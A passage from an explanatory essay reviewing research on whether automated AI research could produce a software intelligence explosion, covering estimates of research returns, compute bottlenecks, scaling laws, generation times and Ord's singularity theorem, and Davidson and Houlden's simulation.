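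Chip research could therefore have had high enough returns to accelerate, even as it became much harder, if better chips had automatically produced more chip researchers. But Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured research by the money spent on it, which pays for equipment as well as people. For a software loop with a fixed stock of chips, the relevant figure is the return to labour alone, which would be lower.

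### Are the estimates too high or too low?

Counting papers or their authors is a poor way to measure research labour, partly because fields borrow from each other. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the work that produced that technique.

Whether such omissions make $r$ too high or too low depends on how fast the missing work grew. If software quality doubles every 9 months and the number of authors counted doubles every 12 months, $r$ appears to be 1.33. But the true value would be 2 if the full research effort doubled every 18 months, and 0.89 if it doubled every 8 months.

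Ho and Whitfill think university research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so estimating $r$ from company staff alone would give too low a value. But Chan and colleagues say counting authors could bias the estimate either way. Bloom's team had the same difficulty and left out the falling price of light because they could not count all the research behind it, from electric generators to LEDs.

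**Growing compute** probably makes the estimates of $r$ too high. AI researchers have had more chips every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may be due to the chips. According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year in recent years and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold a year. If staff were the only input, $r$ would be about 1.3. But compute accounts for around two-thirds of research spending, and giving it that much weight lowers $r$ to about 0.96.

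Unlimited compute for experiments would not entirely solve this problem, because some new algorithms are useful mainly in larger models. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but innovations that work equally well at any scale contributed only a 2.6-fold gain. If software had improved only at that slower rate, $r$ would be about 0.1. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and test.

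A value of 0.1 is too pessimistic for a leading company, whose models are already large enough to benefit from such algorithms. But nobody knows how many more of these algorithms it could find without making its models even larger. This is probably the most serious source of error in estimating $r$, because correcting for it could plausibly bring $r$ below 1.

A third difficulty is that most estimates of $r$ measure training efficiency, or how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips, but does not necessarily let it run more copies. Using these estimates in the growth equation requires assuming that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers.

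That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Tadepalli notes that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a few brilliant researchers can do what no number of ordinary ones could, greater ability is worth more than the equation assumes, and $r$ is too low. But if AI's intelligence has grown more slowly than its training efficiency, $r$ could be too high.

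Ord says the standard equation describes an explosion of AI labour, not of intelligence. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

Tadepalli tries to avoid the problem by measuring the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, since reducing it directly allows more copies to run. The main evidence comes from the prices of running openly available models on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for better hardware, Tadepalli finds that efficiency improved about 3.2-fold a year. Because this result covers few models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates from training, which lowers the estimate of $r$ from about 1.36 to 1.07.

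To measure the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for each input. The returns to efficiency were above 1 in 56% of them. An explosion in Tadepalli's model also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, because the model does not assume full automation. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on ranges chosen to cover conflicting evidence.

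Leaving out **post-training gains** makes estimates of $r$ too low. These are improvements made after a model's main training run, through fine-tuning, better instructions, or software that lets the model use tools. Eth and Davidson report that one such improvement can raise performance on a particular kind of task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. They think gains like these could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two. But a single fivefold gain would not raise $r$ in the long run, because that would require software to keep improving faster. Reasoning models may be a sign that it has. A major study of language-model efficiency used in these estimates ends in 2023, before those models appeared.

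The equation may also be unreliable at the speeds of an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time, which implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But some discoveries have to come before others, so the equation may predict too much acceleration even if the estimate of $r$ is right. In addition, $r$ must eventually fall to 0 as software approaches the physical limits of what a fixed set of chips can do.

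### Experiments that could settle more

Ho and Whitfill doubt that further analysis of the same historical data will help much, so they propose experiments. To find out how much progress depends on compute, one could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful ideas they produce. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, growth in compute would explain less of past progress, and current estimates of $r$ would be more believable.

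Ho and Whitfill would also test whether algorithms that work in small models still work in large ones. Testing at full size would require as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could do it. A third set of experiments would separate improvements in algorithms from improvements in training data. If better data explained most past progress, they would consider an explosion less likely, although AI might learn to produce better data for itself.

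*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, raises another objection: experiments in the next year or two would probably use AI that still can't do all of AI research. The parts it can't do would produce diminishing returns, so the results could not show what fully automated research would do. This is a good reason to be cautious about experiments in which AI does the research, but it is less of a problem for tests of whether algorithms work at larger scales, because those results don't depend on who invented the algorithms.

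AI companies could also provide evidence from their own records. Chan and colleagues want to know how much companies spend on human researchers, experiments, and running AI that does research. Tadepalli thinks the most valuable thing to measure is how quickly leading models are becoming more efficient at a fixed level of performance, because existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli's simulations are ranked by how fast efficiency improved, an explosion occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth and none of the slowest fifth.

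## Would a fixed stock of chips stop the acceleration?

Tadepalli ran simulations in which an explosion occurred about half the time, but left open whether automated researchers would run short of chips for their experiments. If the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, millions of AI researchers would have to share about as much computing power as a few thousand people use now.

Researchers need experiments because nobody can reliably tell from an idea alone whether it will improve a model. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Other ideas work only at large scale. GPT-2, for example, was probably too weak to benefit from being trained to reason step by step.

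Experiments use most of the computing power that AI companies spend on research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that these companies can borrow ideas from the leaders but still have to find out what works.

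AI systems that do research also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1% or less at the start, so this competition for chips was small until recently.

### How easily can thinking replace chips?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. A taxi company needs a driver for every car, so hiring more drivers without buying cars achieves nothing, and σ is 0. A farm can remove weeds by hand or by machine, so extra workers can largely replace a machine, and σ is high. AI research is in between. More researchers could plan each experiment more carefully and so run fewer, but they would still need to run some.

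Whitfill and Wu combine research compute $K$ and research labour $L$ into a single quantity, research effort $F$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the weight given to compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes $F = K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with equal weight on each ($\gamma = 0.5$).

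| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | About 250,000 | None |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort no matter how much labour is added. A study cited in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts σ at about 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing. At that value, even unlimited superhuman researchers would make AI software improve only about six times as fast.

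Whitfill and Wu then put research effort into the growth equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\varphi} F^{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant and $\varphi$ is $1-\beta$. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher can, so that $L$ grows with software quality $A$. Whether growth keeps accelerating then depends on σ:

| σ | Condition for acceleration | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\varphi + \lambda > 1$ | $r$ must be above 1, as if chips didn't matter |
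| Exactly 1 | $\varphi + (1-\gamma)\lambda > 1$ | $r$ must be above $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Below 1 | $\varphi > 1$ | Ideas must get easier to find |

In the middle case, which uses Ho and Whitfill's weight of about two-thirds for compute, $r$ would have to exceed 3, well above any of their central estimates.

When σ is below 1, research effort eventually gets so close to its ceiling that it is practically constant. Software can then accelerate only if each improvement makes the next one easier, which is what $\varphi > 1$ means. But then a fixed human staff would also cause an explosion, because its research effort is constant too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and it also seems implausible given that AI companies have needed ever more staff and chips to keep up their rate of progress.

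These conditions describe the long run, and research could speed up a lot before then. If σ is 0.83 and λ is 1, a thousand times as much labour would speed up research tenfold, so a year's progress would take about five weeks. The pace would later fall as ideas got harder to find, but by then years of progress might have happened within months, which would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

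### Two readings of the same spending

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company responds to a 1% change in relative prices by changing its ratio of computing power to staff by 2%, σ is 2.

They did this calculation in two ways. The first counts all research compute equally and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace chips. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, though the model doesn't allow negative values. On that estimate, extra AI researchers would add little or nothing without more large experiments.

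The same spending can support both answers. Suppose a company spends $10 million on researchers and $10 million on compute. The price of compute then falls by 90%, and the company raises its compute budget to $100 million without hiring anyone. A tenfold change in relative prices has led to 100 times as much compute per researcher, which gives a σ of 2. The company appears to have switched readily to the cheaper input.

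But suppose its largest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train as before. The company can still run only the same number of full-size experiments, and each costs ten times as much. It pays the higher price without running fewer of them, as if researchers could not replace experiments at all, so σ is 0.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees, and many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI.

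Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that would make it nine times final training compute. The ratio affects σ only if it changes over time. Such changes are a particular problem for the second version, because assuming a constant ratio there means assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

The first version's estimate isn't robust either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu recalculated the price of compute in another way. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and 2.58 is above it. They also point out that if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the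 researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Can small experiments predict large models?

The two versions differ on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this, but if the fraction stays constant, it doesn't change σ or the conditions for an explosion. To escape the limit, researchers would have to keep shrinking the fraction and still be able to predict full-size results.

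The best reason to think they could is scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to training runs of different sizes, that predict how a model's errors will fall as it gets more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that a general index of AI ability, plotted against the logarithm of compute, has followed a nearly straight line over many factors of ten. A company can therefore train several small models with a new method, fit a line to the results, and extend it to predict how a larger model would perform.

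Historical evidence also supports this. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of nearly full-size experiments anyone could run has fallen. Forethought argues that progress in algorithms would have slowed if such experiments were essential, but that progress did not slow.

However, some of that progress may have come from the larger runs themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times obtained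 by multiplying their separate effects.

The missing gains seemed to depend on scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient when both had to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that took more compute. Extending these lines to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, well below what the very largest used, gave a total improvement of 3,360-fold. (Tadepalli's figure of 6,930 comes from an earlier version of the same study.)

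The move to the transformer and a better rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data account for 88% of that total, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Measured efficiency can grow even when nobody invents anything. Suppose developers train the same transformer design with more compute every year. Its efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM given the same compute, but not at all when measured against a slightly simpler transformer. If much of the measured progress in software is of this kind, that progress would stop when the supply of chips stopped growing, however many AI researchers a company had.

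*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had looked for gains that depend on scale and found them negligible. It fitted formulas to the published results of models that differed in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Their evidence is therefore more direct, but they had to extrapolate from models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic because it spans about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments with training data, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason why AI kept improving in 2025, when training compute hardly grew.

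How fast would software improve if compute didn't grow? Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay the same. Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress, including better data and fine-tuning, is tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. Efficiency would double every 18 months at 1.6-fold a year and every 3.6 months at tenfold.

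According to Gundlach and colleagues, gains that depend on scale are also harder to discover because they may look modest in a small test. One of their two main examples, the better rule for dividing compute, had almost no advantage at small sizes. The other, the transformer, would have shown its advantage over the LSTM in a small test, and tests at several sizes would have shown that advantage growing.

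The worse rule came from a scaling law that researchers at OpenAI published in 2020. Later work found that it was wrong partly because their models were too small, and Google DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, following the old rule would have made training a typical notable model 3.7 times as expensive. Scaling laws can therefore replace many large experiments, but a company still needs some to find out when a law has stopped working.

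### Three ways round the limit

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and fully automated research accelerates if $r$ is above 1, just as it would if chips didn't matter. Forethought considers this a serious flaw in the argument that chips would stop an explosion, because the number of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips doesn't.

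The weakness is that the models' ability keeps rising. A company that uses better software to train a stronger model on all its chips will need just as many chips as before to test the next idea at full size. It could instead put off building stronger models and use each software gain to run experiments with less compute, but it would then have more and more AI researchers who were no cleverer than before. The compute needed for experiments might also fall more slowly than the compute needed for AI labour, since experiments mostly involve training models rather than running them. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two improvements limits progress.

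**Better choice of experiments.** The best model in *TasteVal* matched human experts with less than half their chip time, and AI could also stop failing experiments sooner. But these gains are limited by how much waste there is to remove. If a company learns nothing from nine in ten of its experiments, perfect choices would give it ten times as many useful ones, and after that the number of chips would limit its research as much as before.

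AI agents have also tended to run out of good ideas sooner than people. In a METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun, described by Cunningham and colleagues, an agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People were still finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This was a single run in the summer of 2026, so a newer agent might get much further.

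Some improvements to AI don't require large experiments, such as faster code, better tools for a finished model, or better practice problems for reinforcement learning. Forethought argues that only one such route has to work, because AI researchers would choose whichever made the best use of plentiful labour. Developers may have neglected methods suited to small training runs because their supply of chips kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI with a fixed supply of chips would look for such methods, as university researchers already do.

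But many of these methods soon reach a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, making fuller use of the chip can at most double its speed. Distillation can save far more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But the company with the strongest model has no better model to copy. Better practice problems look more promising because AI can write them and automatic checks can grade the answers, but nobody knows how much they could improve a model without more compute.

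Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite the shortage of chips. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, thinks chips will probably be a strong constraint, but still gives about a 15% chance of software progress on that scale. Their estimates are closer than their arguments. Both estimates are for a very large increase, and even a hundredfold increase in a year would be extraordinary.

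### Could mathematics replace experiments?

If AI becomes superhuman at mathematics first, it might work out which training methods are best instead of testing them. In principle, thought can replace experiments completely. Forethought gives a toy example in which unlimited AI researchers do all of a neural network's calculations in their heads. In practice, this would take far more compute than running the network, because an AI model uses billions of operations to write a single word, and those operations need chips too. Theory saves compute only if working out a result takes fewer operations than the experiment would.

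Mathematical analysis has sometimes reduced the need for large experiments. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI analyzed very wide neural networks to work out how a model's training settings should change as the model grows. They found good settings for a model with 40 million parameters and successfully transferred them to one with 6.7 billion, so they didn't have to search for settings at the larger size.

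Gundlach and colleagues provide a smaller example. They used a formula to calculate how much efficiency is lost by following OpenAI's old scaling rule, without training any large models. But they could do this only because Google DeepMind had already found the correct rule by experiment.

Proof can replace some tests. If AI proves that faster code always gives the same output as the old code, nobody has to train a model to check that the change is harmless. This suits AI's present strengths, but it only helps make existing methods run faster, and the gains from that are limited.

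Theory has been a poor guide to the larger questions. Much theoretical work suggested that the benefits of scale depend mainly on the training data, but Gundlach and colleagues found that they also depend heavily on the model's design. Even a correct theorem may have little practical value. For decades, mathematicians have known ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI, that are faster than the usual ones only when the matrices are far too large for any computer.

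A deeper difficulty is that a proof needs exact definitions. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, but nobody has an equally exact description of human language, or of what makes one set of texts better than another for teaching a model to plan. A theorem about training has to use simplified descriptions of these things, and only an experiment can show whether the simplification matters.

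Superhuman mathematics is therefore more likely to let researchers run more experiments on the same chips than to make experiments unnecessary. If a better theory let them predict a large model's behaviour from tests a tenth of the present size, they could run ten times as many tests. To sustain an explosion, they would need to keep finding improvements like that. The 2022 theory is the clearest example so far.

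## How fast could the loop turn, and could it reach a singularity?

If researchers kept finding ways to get more out of the same chips, the growth equation would predict infinitely many doublings of software quality in a finite time. In an example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The first nine take about 17 months, and all the rest together would take another seven weeks.

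This is a mathematical singularity, and it follows from the form of the equation. Once AI does all the research, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{q}$$

where $A$ is software quality, $k$ is a constant and $q$ is $1+\lambda-\beta$. If $q$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If $q$ is even slightly above 1, which is the same as $r$ being above 1, $A$ reaches infinity on a definite date. Tadepalli uses a more detailed model, but there too the conditions for a lasting acceleration are also the conditions for reaching infinity.

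Toby Ord argues that such models fail to distinguish growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that eventually outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. For example, if $dA/dt$ equals $A \log A$ instead of a power of $A$, $A$ grows as an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. Ord admits that few equations of this sort produce growth between an exponential and a singularity. But the range between the two becomes much wider once a model includes the time each improvement takes.

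### Improvement in steps

The growth equation assumes that every gain feeds back into research instantly. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord compares this delay to the feedback howl between a microphone and its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. In AI development, each step can last months.

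Ord calls the length of one full turn of the loop the "generation time." If this time never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount to $A$, so $A$ is still finite on that date.

Suppose $A$ starts at 2 and is squared every three months, going to 4, 16, 256 and so on. After two years it has 78 digits but is still finite. The growth equation spreads the same gains smoothly over time, so $A$ reaches infinity in about two months, before the first three-month turn of the loop is over.

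A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and to shrink fast enough. Let $T_n$ be the time that turn $n$ takes and $\Delta A_n$ the amount it adds to $A$. Ord's theorem is that

$$A \text{ has a singularity} \iff \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite and } \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite.}$$

To reach a singularity, the loop must complete infinitely many turns in a finite time, and the gains from those turns must add up to infinity. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many stages. Both requirements are necessary, because total progress stays finite if the loop turns only finitely many times, however large the gains, or if the gains from infinitely many turns have a finite sum.

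The generation time can shrink to zero without meeting the Zeno condition. If the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time still grows without limit, and only about 12,000 turns fit into the first ten years.

Ord uses two extreme cases to show how little the size of the gains matters. In the first, turn $n$ takes $1/n$ years and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. In the second, turn $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just $1/n$ to $A$. Only the second case has a singularity.

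But the second case reaches its singularity after about 101 years, and by year 50 it has gained only about 69 times what the first turn added. In the first case, if $A$ starts at 1, it grows to a 620-digit number in little more than two years. So whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how dramatic that growth would be to live through.

### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simpler example in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed every couple of years. If AI took over the research behind this, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed, so the next would take half as long. The doublings would take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. Those times add up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

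Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. The table shows how many times faster computers would be than at the start.

| Time since the start | No minimum | One-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3½ years | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 64 |
| 5 years | | About 260,000 |
| 6 years | | About 1 billion |

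With the minimum, growth eventually becomes exponential, multiplying speed by 4,096 every year. The two versions are identical for almost the first four years, so nobody could tell from the curve alone during that time which one they were in.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later showed that the machines' speed need not grow exponentially for the argument to work. Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time if generation $n$ is $n^2$ times as fast as the first, but not if it is only $n$ times as fast.

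### Rising growth rates are not enough

Ord points out that a growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity, although the standard equation implies one whenever the rate rises. Suppose AI's ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. After $t$ months, ability will have grown by a factor of about $e^{0.05t^2}$. That factor is about 1,300 after a year and 3 trillion after two, but it is finite at every date.

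Falling doubling times can mislead in the same way. If $A$ starts at 2 and squares itself every three months, it doubles once in the first turn, twice in the second and four times in the third. The average doubling time halves with every turn and approaches zero, but the generation time stays at three months, so there is no singularity.

No measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because the theorem depends on what happens over infinitely many turns of the loop. Ord would still count an estimate of $r$ above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know whether the returns were changing and how far the generation time could fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and for reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

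### How short could one turn be?

Some loops in AI development are much faster than others. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

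Epoch AI found that the time spent training leading language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a company would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms.

This reasoning also suggests that training runs would get shorter during an explosion. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they improved ten times as fast while the chips stayed the same, the same calculation would put the longest worthwhile run at about a month.

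A company can also use software gains to train models faster. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for training, the company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson roughly estimates that software would have to double five times for the pace of progress to double if retraining weren't needed, and six times if it were, with the extra doubling used to halve the training time. Acceleration would then take only about 20% longer.

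That estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes 100 days, the delay is much greater. Davidson calculated how long his model would then take to reach infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if runs start at 30 days | Months if runs start at 100 days |
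|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concludes from results like these that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become shorter first, or companies find large gains that don't require a new model. His model can reach infinity only because it has no minimum generation time.

Post-training doesn't require a new model, so it could let the loop turn several times between main training runs. But Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either post-training or faster training can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

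*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a loop in which an improvement in AI speeds up later research, but only after a fixed delay. The model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is 2 and the delay is three months, the effect of a small extra improvement can at most double every three months, however productive research becomes. More research resources can bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter delay or stronger feedback can raise the limit.

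### Work that has to wait its turn

Even a company with millions of AI researchers could not do all its research at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install and test them, and then build on the results. The standard growth equation does not include this limit.

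Trammell sees two reasons why AI research can't be split up indefinitely. One is that the steps of a computation often have to happen in order. For example, each of DeepSeek's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning began with the model that the previous step had produced. If no step could take less than ten seconds, such a run would last at least 29 hours, however many chips the company had. Faster chips would help, but in a software-only explosion the chips stay roughly the same.

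The other reason is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI has advantages here, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain from replacing human researchers. But copies of one model also tend to share biases, so they may all miss the same idea.

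Trammell adds a quantity to the growth model, the amount of research that people or AI systems can usefully do at the same time. Better tools for coordinating agents would raise it, for example. If it rises as fast as the automated workforce grows, the standard prediction of an explosion still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower too. If it rises more slowly still, automation speeds up progress but does not keep accelerating it.

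Hardly anyone has tried to measure this quantity. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Researchers could see at what point extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that point.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Instead, progress might start as an exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI takes over and generation times shrink. Once they can't shrink any further, progress would become a much faster exponential, and it would finally level off as AI approaches some ceiling. The absence of a singularity would be little comfort, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, each year would bring a decade of progress.

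### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

How much progress might fit into a year? Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. Each run of the simulation picks a value for four inputs at random from these ranges:

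| Input | Range | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | Researchers' opinions and simple models |
| $r$, adjusted for a fixed stock of chips | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Data on computer vision, then five adjustments |
| Room for software to improve | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 | Largely guesswork |
| Doublings of research speed for each doubling of researchers | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Assumptions about duplicated work and the importance of chips |

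The simulation gave these probabilities for packing several years of AI progress, at the pace of the early 2020s, into a much shorter time:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden's main result is a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, though they warn against trusting more than one significant figure. For scale, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

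The one-year results depend heavily on the guess about the immediate speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress and growing compute the other half. For software alone to produce three years of total progress in one year, it must improve six times as fast as before. The chance of drawing an immediate speed-up at least that large from their range is about 60%. Ten years of progress requires a twentyfold speed-up, and the chance of drawing one at least that large is about 17%. A simulation in which progress jumped to a new speed and stayed there would give almost the same one-year results.

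The four-month results depend on later acceleration, because ten years of progress in four months would require software to improve 60 times as fast as before, well above the largest immediate speed-up in the range.

The evidence for the immediate speed-up is thin. One main source is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. The median for $r$ rests on more data, but also on large adjustments. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to about 4, because better training produces more capable AI and the data leave out post-training. They then lower it to 1.2, mainly to allow for the fixed stock of chips and the ideas that will already be used up by the time AI takes over the research.

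They also assume that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is exactly 1. If it is lower, a shortage of chips would limit progress more than it does in the simulation. But they assume that the stock of chips doesn't grow, which probably makes their estimate of total progress too low.

A second version of the simulation includes retraining and gives almost the same results. However, it assumes that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, with no minimum. If Ord is right that training time has a minimum, both versions probably overestimate the chance of the most extreme results, such as ten years of progress in four months.

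### Where would software progress stop?

Davidson and Houlden are least confident in their estimate of the room for improvement. They estimate that matching the efficiency of human learning would gain two to six factors of ten, and guess that software could go another four to ten beyond the brain. Their reasons are that people live too briefly to learn from much data, that they spend little of that time studying AI research, and that evolution had to build the brain from cells that communicate slowly. The separate estimates added up to an upper figure of 14 factors of ten, which they cut to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

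In the simulation, $r$ falls by the same amount with each doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. With the median distance of 11 factors of ten, software progress would speed up for a little under two factors of ten and then slow down for the rest. Davidson and Houlden say the true pattern could easily be very different, with returns falling much sooner or staying high until software is close to the limit.

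An explosion could also stop far below any ultimate limit on intelligence. Ord suggests it might reach the best that neural networks can do, or run out of training data on subjects people rarely write about. In Burtsev's model, a period of self-amplifying progress can also end as research gets harder, although a new scientific idea could allow further progress.

### Infinity can depend on the measure

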